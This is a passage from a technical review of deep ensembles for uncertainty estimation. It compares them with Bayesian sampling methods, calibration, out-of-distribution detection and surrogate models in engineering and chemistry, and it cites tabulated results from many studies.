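| HMC | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical sampling with momentum | 89.6% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |

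On ordinary images, the ensemble closed about two-thirds of the gap between a single network and the level set by HMC's own variation. It came closer to HMC than variational inference did, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued it would. The last two rows show stochastic-gradient samplers, which train on small batches like an ordinary network but add random noise to each step, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. Both samplers came closer to HMC than the ensemble did, and they were more accurate on ordinary images.

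HMC beat the ensemble in accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. It was also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images from low confidence in its predictions. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, HMC's AUROC was 0.881 for house numbers and 0.857 for CIFAR-100 images, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A method designed for detection, which measures how far a network's internal features are from those of the training data, scored 0.991 and 0.882. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise rate single networks with distance-based measures, which need much less computation than an ensemble, among the best detectors.

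The comparison left out data augmentation (training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image) because the random copies make the likelihood hard to define. It therefore doesn't show that HMC would beat an ensemble trained with augmentation, which is the usual practice.

On corrupted images the order reversed. HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, six points below the ensemble's and no better than a single network's. Sharpening the posterior, so that it concentrates more on the best-fitting weights, made HMC much more robust. The ensemble did better under shift, but its predictions were quite different from the posterior's, so a good score on corrupted data is not evidence that an ensemble approximates Bayesian inference, at least with the standard Gaussian prior used here.

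### Predicting several outcomes together

A score for joint predictions can show whether an ensemble's members disagree, which a score for one prediction at a time can't. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to land heads every time or tails every time. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. Over two tosses, each of the four possible results has a 25% chance with the fair coin, while the other coin has a 50% chance of two heads and a 50% chance of two tails.

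An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying the probabilities within each member and then averaging over the members. If member m gives "yes" a probability of pₘ, the ensemble's probability of two "yes" outcomes at the same input is

(1/M) Σ pₘ² = p̄² + variance of the pₘ

The variance across members therefore adds directly to the score. If five members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.128 and the score is 0.25 + 0.128 = 0.378. If all five predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the score is 0.25.

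The Neural Testbed generates artificial classification problems with known true probabilities. Each problem has two input features, and a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units determines the class probabilities. The researchers tuned each method and trained it on datasets of several sizes and noise levels. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities (lower is better), both for single test labels and for ten labels jointly.

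| Method | One label | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same in the first column. In the second, the plain ensemble scores about the same as a single network, which can't represent this kind of dependence. Adding randomised prior functions, which are fixed random networks that keep the members' predictions different where there is no data, reduced the divergence by a quarter. The benefit was greatest with few training points. Stochastic-gradient sampling did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

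The test favours methods with a suitable prior, because the random network that generates each problem resembles those used as prior functions. Changing the generating network's width and activation function gave similar results, but the problems still came from a random network. For real data, nobody knows whether the true function resembles a draw from the prior.

Joint predictions matter most when a program chooses actions and learns from the results. A program designed to get as many heads as possible should try the second coin first, because one toss shows whether to keep using it. In the researchers' decision task, a method's performance correlated strongly with its joint score but not significantly with its single-label score. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues also prove that a model can predict single labels almost perfectly and still lead to decisions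 no better than random guesses, but that decisions are guaranteed to be nearly optimal if the model's errors on joint predictions are small.

That paper introduces the epinet, a small network that adds this kind of variation to an existing large one. For an input x, the epinet takes features φ(x) from the large network, together with a random vector z drawn from a Gaussian, and adds two corrections to the large network's logits μ(x):

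f(x, z) = μ(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + fixed(φ(x), z)

The fixed part is a prior function, and training adjusts the learned part until the sum of the two parts fits the data for all likely values of z. Where the data doesn't determine the answer, predictions still vary with z. Each value of z acts as another ensemble member, but the large network runs only once per input.

On ImageNet, a network with an epinet was better than an ensemble of 100 networks at jointly predicting ten or more labels, and it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed predictions for single labels. With randomly chosen inputs, such differences would have appeared only in very large batches, so the researchers used a sampling scheme that reveals them in smaller ones. Good joint predictions therefore don't require a large ensemble, but the size of the epinet's advantage depends on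 the choice of inputs.

### Ensembles whose members are Bayesian

A plain ensemble leaves out the spread within each mode. One way to include it is to make each member a Bayesian approximation. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using five combinations of dataset and network that covered photographs, film reviews and molecular energies. They trained 30 networks for each combination and formed ensembles of up to 20. Their methods for adding spread around each member included SWAG, a Laplace approximation applied only to the last layer, and Monte Carlo dropout, for which they trained separate networks. SWAG continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights that the network passes through. The table gives the NLL on CIFAR-100.

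| Members | Plain | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.942 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.797 |

All three Bayesian methods improved a single network, but with five members the plain ensemble did better. On all five combinations, five plain networks had a much lower NLL than one network with any of the Bayesian additions. On four of them, two plain networks were enough to get a lower NLL.

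Dropout was an exception among large ensembles. With 20 members, it still gave a better NLL on film reviews (0.381 against 0.388) and on molecules. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks were simply better regularised. SWAG also centres each Gaussian on the average of the weights it visits, and using that average without the spread often worked better than the full method.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the plain ensemble's lead. Drawing more than 200 samples from the Bayesian ensembles made no difference. Unequal weights didn't help either, since the weights that best predicted held-out CIFAR images were almost exactly equal. This supports weighting the ensemble's members equally for prediction on familiar images, but it doesn't show that the modes have equal posterior mass. Shrinking the Gaussians, however, nearly always improved the predictions.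 The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though their NLL was somewhat worse on familiar ones.

A sampler can explore the posterior around each ensemble member without assuming it is Gaussian. In 2024, Sommer and colleagues proposed using a trained ensemble as the first stage of Bayesian inference. They started a separate sampling chain from each member, so that no chain had to search for a good region first, and reported competitive predictions and uncertainty estimates. In 2025 they replaced the sampler with one that was up to ten times faster and predicted at least as well.

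### Calibrating the members

Jordahn and colleagues suggest a possible reason why better members can make a worse ensemble. They tuned each Bayesian member separately, which improves its calibration, but averaging calibrated models can produce an underconfident ensemble, as Wu and Gales observed in 2021. Suppose two models answer a yes/no question with even prior odds, each using an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each model is calibrated if it assigns its answer a probability of 80%. When the two agree, their average is still 80%, but the answer is correct with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. Overconfident members can offset this underconfidence.

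The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. A single SWAG network had an ECE of 0.020, far better than the plain network's 0.066. With 20 members, the SWAG ensemble's ECE rose to 0.079, while the plain ensemble's was 0.049.

Calibration also affects how large the ensemble's lead over a single network appears. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but they cite a 2021 finding by Rahaman and Thiery that the lead narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. Going by Ovadia and colleagues' medians under corruption, temperature scaling of one network on CIFAR-10 closed 53% of the NLL gap between it and the ensemble, and 87% of the ECE gap. On ImageNet it closed only 16% and 43%. A comparison with an uncalibrated single network therefore overstates what the extra members contribute. Calibration doesn't explain the whole advantage, though, because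 temperature scaling never changes which class a network ranks first and so can't reproduce the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

### Small datasets and graphs

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with thousands of training examples or more. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on five regression datasets with 30 to 500 training points. For each size, the researchers drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and used a statistical model to estimate which of two methods had the better average CRPS. All the neural networks learned a variance, so ensembles no longer had the advantage they may have had in 2017. The table gives the probability that Monte Carlo dropout was better than the ensemble, so values near 0 favour the ensemble.

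| Dataset | 30 points | 50 points | 100 points | 200 points | 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Building energy | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

Dropout was reliably better on the robot-arm data, although the ensemble had done better on NLL there in 2017 with far more training points. The ensemble was better on the yacht data, and the better method on the energy data changed as the training set grew. Variational inference also did better than the ensemble on the synthetic data with 500 points, where its average CRPS was 0.162 against 0.170.

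These probabilities describe averages over many training sets, and a single experiment is much less reliable. With 50 synthetic training points, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments. Zhan and colleagues estimate that at least 200 points are needed to raise this to 80%. A benchmark that trains each method on one small dataset can therefore easily rank them incorrectly.

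Ensembles can also fail because of the architecture. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tests graph networks, which pass information between connected points, on a road-network benchmark. An ensemble of five had a significantly worse NLL than a trivial baseline and was only marginally better than one network. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the training points, where it should have been lowest. A Bayesian graph network trained by variational inference, a method that ensembles usually beat on photographs, beat both the baseline and the ensemble, even though the researchers had to make it smaller to train it.

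## Experiments on whether disagreement itself carries the information

An ensemble can do well in benchmarks for two reasons. Averaging its members' predictions makes it more accurate, as enlarging a single network might, and disagreement among the members may help identify unfamiliar inputs in a way that a single network cannot. If the ensemble's advantage comes only from accuracy, a larger network that matches it on familiar data should also match it on shifted data. If disagreement carries information of its own, it should be higher on unfamiliar inputs even when the members are as confident on them as on familiar ones.

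### Comparing inputs on which the members are equally confident

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the prediction about disagreement. They measured a network's own uncertainty as 1 − Σₖ p(k)², which is zero when the network gives one class all the probability. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their probabilities.

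The researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test sets contained the same classes as the training data, but in newly collected or corrupted photographs. As in earlier work, the variance among the members' predictions was higher on the shifted images. The researchers then compared only images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. On these, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images, and the remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

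Shifted data therefore raised disagreement only because it contained more images on which each network was already unsure. Disagreement added almost no information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues also ran exact Bayesian inference on a model that allowed it, and the variance stayed higher on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. They conclude that an ensemble's members shouldn't be treated as true posterior samples.

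Results might differ for images of unknown classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for several scores. The energy score, −log Σ exp(logit), is high when all the logits are low.

| Score | Mean of nine sets | Similar ImageNet classes | Nature photographs (iNaturalist) |
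|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

Mutual information was worse than the entropy of one network at detecting unfamiliar images, because it is high only when members are confident in different answers. If five members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the average prediction has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information is only about 0.01 bits. Every member gave similarly uncertain predictions for many of the unfamiliar images, so mutual information missed images that entropy flagged.

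The ensemble beat a single network even when the score was the members' average entropy, which ignores their disagreement. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate detector. The detectors miss different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. On their account, variety among the members helps through averaging, without any need to measure disagreement.

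The exception was a set of images chosen because they fool a network into a confident answer. Mutual information was the best score on these images, probably because confident members could contradict one another.

### Replacing the ensemble with a larger network

Abe and colleagues also tested whether a larger network can replace an ensemble. They plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Single networks lay close to a line, and ensembles fell on nearly the same one. Ensembling showed no extra benefit in NLL, the Brier score or a measure of calibration either. An ensemble therefore outperforms its members on shifted images by about as much as one would expect of any network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

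They then compared an ensemble of four residual networks with one network four times as wide. The two had nearly equal Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single small network. These gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new version. Since the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member equals the variance of the members' predictions, they conclude that disagreement estimates how much a larger network would improve a prediction.

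The correlations alone are weak evidence for this. Both gains are measured from the small network's score, and any better model has more room to improve on images that the small network got badly wrong. The comparison with the controls is more informative. The two gains were about as similar to each other as the gains of two equally accurate ensembles, or of two equally accurate single networks.

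Dern and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their random-feature model, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features have nearly the same error. Their experiments with small neural networks on house prices showed the same pattern.

More recent work on language models found a different result when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (pieces of words), tuning the settings separately for each network size. By fitting curves to the results, they estimated that the lowest possible loss was 3.43 for a single network of unlimited size and 3.34 for an ensemble of unlimited networks with 300 million parameters each. An ensemble of three of these smaller networks already had a loss below 3.43. With settings chosen for a large ensemble, which used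 more passes through the data and a weaker penalty on large weights, the estimated limit fell to 3.27. These settings make each member overfit more, which may help the members learn different features of the text.

Two theoretical results suggest that whether to add ensemble members or enlarge the network depends on the amount of data. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that, with unlimited fresh data and a fixed amount of computation, enlarging the network is better as long as a larger network has both less bias and less variance. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) studies repeated data in a simplified model. It proves that an ensemble of five networks, each with half a parameter per training example, can beat every individual network with between half a parameter and one parameter per example, even if each individual network's training is stopped at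 the best time.

A larger network is thus a good substitute for an ensemble in some settings but not all. Even where data is plentiful, finding a network that works as a substitute can take effort. For example, Ovadia and colleagues doubled a network's filters and saw no benefit under heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues therefore still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

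### Pushing the members apart

If disagreement were valuable in itself, training the members to disagree more should help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles, most with four members. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement, and tried four versions of it.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a strong reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Penalising disagreement hurt more than half of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty than without it.

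Making ensemble members disagree more can raise the ensemble's negative log-likelihood (NLL) when the members are already confident and correct, as large networks usually are. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's NLL is 0.01. No member can rise by more than 0.01, so they can differ by more than that only if at least one falls. If one falls to 0.59, the average falls to 0.89 and the NLL rises to 0.12. If all four members instead predict 0.5, two can rise to 0.7 while two fall to 0.3, and the average stays at 0.5.

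An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward produced high disagreement, so the added disagreement was a poor sign of error. The extra disagreement would do no harm if training could limit it to images that the ensemble gets wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which those are.

Two further results support the explanation. Large regression networks, whose outputs have no upper limit, could benefit from the reward, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The reward also did less harm to classifiers trained with a loss that discourages extreme confidence.

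Abe and colleagues then looked at disagreement that doesn't make the individual members worse. They combined networks of different designs but similar accuracy into more than 1,000 ensembles. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, mixing designs helped slightly. But the best ensembles consisted of the best networks, which made very similar predictions.

These experiments measured the quality of predictions, but a change that makes predictions worse can still make disagreement better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's CIFAR-10 experiment, pushing the members' outputs apart lowered accuracy but slightly improved detection based on disagreement.

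### The ratio of disagreement to error

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, show that the benefit of voting depends on essentially the ratio that Fort and colleagues used, the rate at which two members give different labels divided by their average error rate. They call it the disagreement-error ratio, or DER. Their measure of benefit is the relative reduction in error when the members vote:

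EIR = (average error of the members − error of the majority vote) / average error of the members

Voting can make things worse in contrived cases, so they assume that the ensemble is "competent". Roughly, this means that narrow majorities for the right answer are at least as common as equally narrow majorities against it. The assumption held in all their tests. For K classes, they prove that

DER ≥ EIR ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] · DER − (3K − 4)/K

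With two classes, the lower bound is DER − 1. If the members have an average error of 20% and two of them disagree on 30% of inputs, DER is 1.5, so voting must remove at least half of the errors. If they disagree on 4%, DER is 0.2, and voting can remove at most a fifth of the errors.

The bounds are loose when there are many classes. With ten classes, the lower bound is positive only if the ratio exceeds 1.44, but Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks had a ratio of 1.07. The experiments are more informative. In six of eight settings, the correlation between the ratio and the benefit was at least 0.96.

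The ratio was low for the networks usually used in deep ensembles. Theisen and colleagues varied the width and batch size of residual networks on CIFAR-10. The ratio fell below 1 only in ensembles whose members all had zero training error, and sometimes it fell sharply once they reached that point. Language models fine-tuned on small datasets also had ratios below 1. Izmailov and colleagues' near-exact posterior samples, which don't fit the training data perfectly, had ratios above 1 and gained much more from voting. Random forests did too, because a decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data.

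A ratio below 1 also means the members share some mistakes, which limits how many errors disagreement can reveal and voting can correct.

### Disagreement hidden by averaging

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a reason why large networks disagree so little. The argument starts with a set of networks divided into groups. If each group's averaged prediction counts as one member of a larger ensemble, the mutual information of all the networks splits into two parts:

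total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

If half of all seeds lead to a network that gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the other half to one that gives it 10%, the mutual information across seeds is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits. When we average the networks in pairs, a quarter of the pairs predict 90%, a quarter predict 10%, and half contain one of each and predict 50%. The average entropy of the pairs is 0.73 bits, which leaves 0.27 bits of disagreement between them, half the original value. With groups of eight, only 0.06 bits remain, and with very large groups almost none.

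The training data and the total disagreement are the same throughout, but the disagreement is now within the groups, so comparing the groups' averages can't detect it.

Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their mutual information on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero, and detection of those photographs became modestly worse. Some of the decline may be due to the smaller number of groups, since two groups give a much noisier estimate than 24.

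A wide network may also behave like such a group, since its later layers average over many units. To test this hypothesis, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the hidden layers up to 128 times as wide. The table gives the average mutual information on three kinds of image, and the AUROC for distinguishing clothing from ordinary digits.

| Width | Ordinary digits | Ambiguous digits | Clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
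|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 8× | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

As the networks got wider, their disagreement on clothing fell by half, although they had learned nothing about clothing. Detection still improved slightly, because disagreement on ordinary digits fell faster, and the ratio of clothing disagreement to digit disagreement rose from about 6 to about 11. Disagreement therefore still ranked inputs well, but a threshold set for narrow networks would miss most of the clothing if applied to wide ones. The entropy of the averaged prediction detected clothing slightly better than disagreement did at every width.

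Kirsch also looked for hidden disagreement inside a single wide network. The method trains ten masks, each of which removes some of the network's units. Training makes the masks differ as much as possible while each reduced network still fits the training data. The ten reduced networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Training the masks to differ may have created the disagreement instead of uncovering it. Entropy computed from the reduced networks was a worse detector than the entropy of the original network.

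Part of the theoretical argument is also doubtful. Kirsch cites neural tangent kernel theory for the claim that infinitely wide networks reach the same function from every seed. The claim doesn't hold for ordinary starting weights, though it does for networks whose output starts at zero and for the scaling under which infinitely wide networks still learn features.

### Model size and training data

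Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured how mutual information depends on network size and the amount of data. They expected mutual information to fall with more data, since new inputs would resemble something the networks had seen, and to rise with more parameters, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

The experiments used ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, disagreement fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on little data, where it was expected to be highest. This low disagreement is the "hole" in the paper's title. In a related result with ten residual networks, adding data increased disagreement when there were fewer than about 1,000 training images.

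The expectation that uncertainty should grow with network size is questionable, because the posterior variance under a fixed prior converges to a finite value in the infinite-width limit. The result for small datasets is harder to defend, because a few hundred training photographs provide very little information about other photographs.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers well when both the networks and the dataset were large. With large networks and little data, it did worse than chance because the networks disagreed less on the house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 images. The same happened with small networks and a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain.

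*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a more general problem with large datasets. It points out that epistemic uncertainty here concerns which label is right, not whether an input is familiar. With enough familiar data, the posterior can narrow until every plausible model gives the same label to an unfamiliar image. Detecting such images by disagreement would then fail even if the ensemble represented the posterior perfectly.

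The most extensive measurements of model size come from language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, begin with the average loss of the members and subtract the part that no model could remove. They divide the rest in two:

- Visible part: the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. With the kind of averaging they mainly use, this equals the members' average divergence from the ensemble, so it measures disagreement.
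- Invisible part: the remaining loss of the ensemble, which includes every error that the members share.

Disagreement between the models and the error they shared both shrank as the models grew, roughly as a power of the number of parameters N. In one family of models that differed only in their seeds, disagreement fell as N^−0.162 and shared error as N^−0.240. Making the models ten times larger would therefore reduce the two by 31% and 42%, respectively. The pattern was similar in the other families, though the estimates depend on how much of the loss is irreducible, which nobody knows exactly.

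Disagreement falls with model size here too, but the error it misses falls faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the models' error. A drop in disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the measure is failing. In the researchers' own small models, more training data had little effect on disagreement once those models had trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This makes it harder to interpret disagreement as uncertainty that more data would remove.

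### Where disagreement adds information

Disagreement should still help separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, even when the predictions for both have equally high entropy. If the members have learned that a digit could be a 4 or a 9, they should all split the probability between the two in the same way.

The separation was weak in Kirsch's experiment. Members disagreed 80% as much on the ambiguous digits as on clothing at the smallest width, and 73% as much at the largest. But these networks had trained only on ordinary digits, so the ambiguous ones were also unfamiliar, and members can agree that an input is ambiguous only if they have learned this from the training data.

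*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compares methods for labelling each part of an image. On most tasks, ensembles mixed up the aleatoric and epistemic estimates less than other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG. The paper suggests that methods based on a single training run produce too little variety, so some epistemic uncertainty ends up in the aleatoric estimate.

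Several recent comparisons also favour disagreement for detecting unfamiliar inputs, contrary to Xia and Bouganis's results:

- In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), which covers tasks with ordered classes, the epistemic measure clearly beat both total and aleatoric uncertainty on every dataset for ensembles of small neural networks. It didn't always do so for ensembles of decision trees.
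- In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), five networks trained on intensive-care records had to flag records of newborns. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the probability of the top class. This was a single ensemble, so the difference could partly be chance.
- In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), mutual information was more informative than entropy for telling CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images used in training, again in a single run. The deep ensemble's members also disagreed on many of the familiar images.

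The type of data may explain part of the conflict. Disagreement works best when each member is confident on unfamiliar inputs, and entropy when each member is uncertain on them. Networks trained on tabular data may more often be confident far from their training data, but none of these studies tests that directly.

It can't be the whole explanation, because *probly* (2026) reports a favourable result on ImageNet itself. When images were scored by epistemic uncertainty, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting nature photographs and textures, two kinds of image that Xia and Bouganis also used. The ensemble had no such lead at deciding which predictions on familiar images to reject. For that task, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends a measure matched to the loss the user cares about. It finds mutual information the most reliable of three epistemic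 measures only for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

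## Tests in science, engineering and medicine

Scientists and engineers can often compare an ensemble's spread with its error, because they can get the correct answer by running a full simulation or asking an expert. They mostly use two measures, coverage and Spearman's rank correlation. Coverage is the share of correct values that fall inside a stated band. A band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain about 95% of them if the errors are Gaussian. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether cases with a larger spread also have larger errors. It is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, since tripling every spread raises the coverage but leaves the ranking unchanged.

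Good results on both measures show that the spread is useful for a particular task. They don't show that it equals the epistemic uncertainty, because noise also contributes to errors and quite different spreads can pass the same tests. Poor coverage can be more conclusive when the data come from a simulation that always returns the same output for the same input. Such data have no noise, so every error comes from something the network failed to learn. If the errors are much larger than the spread implies, the spread must be missing part of the epistemic uncertainty.

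### Networks that replace slow simulations

An engineering surrogate is a network that predicts a simulation's output in a fraction of the time. Tangsali and colleagues trained their surrogates on the airflow around 3,252 cars with fastback (sloping) rears and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars. The five ensemble members did not output a variance, so the spread of their predictions was the only uncertainty estimate. The table gives the coverage of the 95% bands and the rank correlation between spread and error across the points on each car's surface.

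| Method | Coverage, fastbacks | Coverage, estates | Rank correlation, fastbacks | Rank correlation, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 68% | 67% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51% | 48% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian process layer, total variance | 90% | 86% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The ensemble located the larger errors fairly well, but its bands were much too narrow. The Gaussian process had better coverage mainly because it also learned a variance for its remaining errors; its posterior standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. An ensemble with variance outputs might have closed much of the gap in coverage.

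The spread was less useful for whole cars than for points on their surfaces. Excluding the cars with the largest average spread only modestly reduced the pressure error for the rest. For drag, the quantity engineers care about, the relation between spread and error was too inconsistent to rank the methods, partly because the members can share a bias.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, found even lower coverage. The networks predicted how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash, given the thickness of its two parts. Chavare trained ten networks on 85 simulations, tested them on five others, and checked the displacement of one point on the beam at 101 moments. The ensemble's two-standard-deviation bands contained the correct value 42% of the time, compared with 100% for Monte Carlo dropout. The table lists the errors over the whole beam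 for each of the five test runs, with the ensemble's errors averaged over its members.

| Thickness of first part | Ensemble error | Ensemble band width | Ensemble coverage | Dropout error | Dropout band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 mm | 2.4% | 2.4 mm | 5% | 3.8% | 14.5 mm |
| 2.00 mm | 2.5% | 3.7 mm | 6% | 3.4% | 14.3 mm |
| 2.79 mm | 3.0% | 11.1 mm | 67% | 4.9% | 12.6 mm |
| 2.77 mm | 3.1% | 11.1 mm | 67% | 5.0% | 14.1 mm |
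| 2.62 mm | 3.6% | 10.0 mm | 65% | 5.5% | 15.3 mm |

In the first two runs, nine members gave almost the same wrong answer. In the other three, the tenth member, whose training had gone badly, widened the band. Its average error was 6.7%, compared with about 2.5% for each of the others. If nine members give the same answer and the tenth is 9 mm away, the standard deviation is 2.7 mm and the band is 10.8 mm wide, so one failed training run could account for nearly all the width. Five networks picked at random from these ten would exclude the failed one half the time.

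The rank correlation between band width and error, calculated from the table, is 0.7 for the ensemble and 0.2 for dropout. Five runs are too few for a reliable comparison, since two unrelated rankings of five items correlate at 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The failed network also raised both the average error and the band width in the same three runs. Those runs are above the 2.6 mm limit that Chavare gives for the first part, so the band may have widened partly because the networks were extrapolating.

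Chavare describes the dropout bands as well calibrated, but the data are too limited to establish this. Successive moments in a crash are closely related, so the five runs are closer to five independent observations than to 505. A band with a true coverage of 80% would contain all five independent values about a third of the time.

Dropout had lower coverage than the ensemble in the car study but much higher coverage in the beam study, although both studies used the same family of networks and adjusted the dropout rates during training. Chavare started those rates at 10% and Tangsali and colleagues at 5%, which may explain some of the difference.

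### Energies of molecules and crystals

Chemists avoid slow quantum-mechanical calculations by using networks as interatomic potentials, which give the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of four networks on 3.76 million molecules outside its training data. The spread of the networks' predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the error. A spread estimated from four networks is noisy, which probably lowered the correlation.

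The researchers also used the spread to flag unreliable predictions, defined as those with an error above 1.64 kilocalories per mole. They flagged the half of the molecules with the larger spread. This classified 57.6% of the molecules correctly, whereas calling every prediction reliable would have been correct for 60%. A fairer baseline is flagging a random half, which would have been correct 50% of the time, so the spread carried some information, though not much. A small classifier that used a single network's internal features was correct for 71.6%, but it was trained on examples of actual errors.

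*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares random starting weights with bootstrapping, dropout and snapshots from a single training run, using networks trained on graphene, graphite and diamond. On held-out atomic arrangements similar to the training data, the spread from random starting weights correlated only weakly with error. Each ensemble had 100 models, so too few members can't explain this result. Bootstrapping gave the strongest correlation, plausibly because its spread includes data uncertainty, but its uncertainty bands were often too narrow, especially for forces. The researchers suspect that resampling changed the data too little because many arrangements came from the same simulations.

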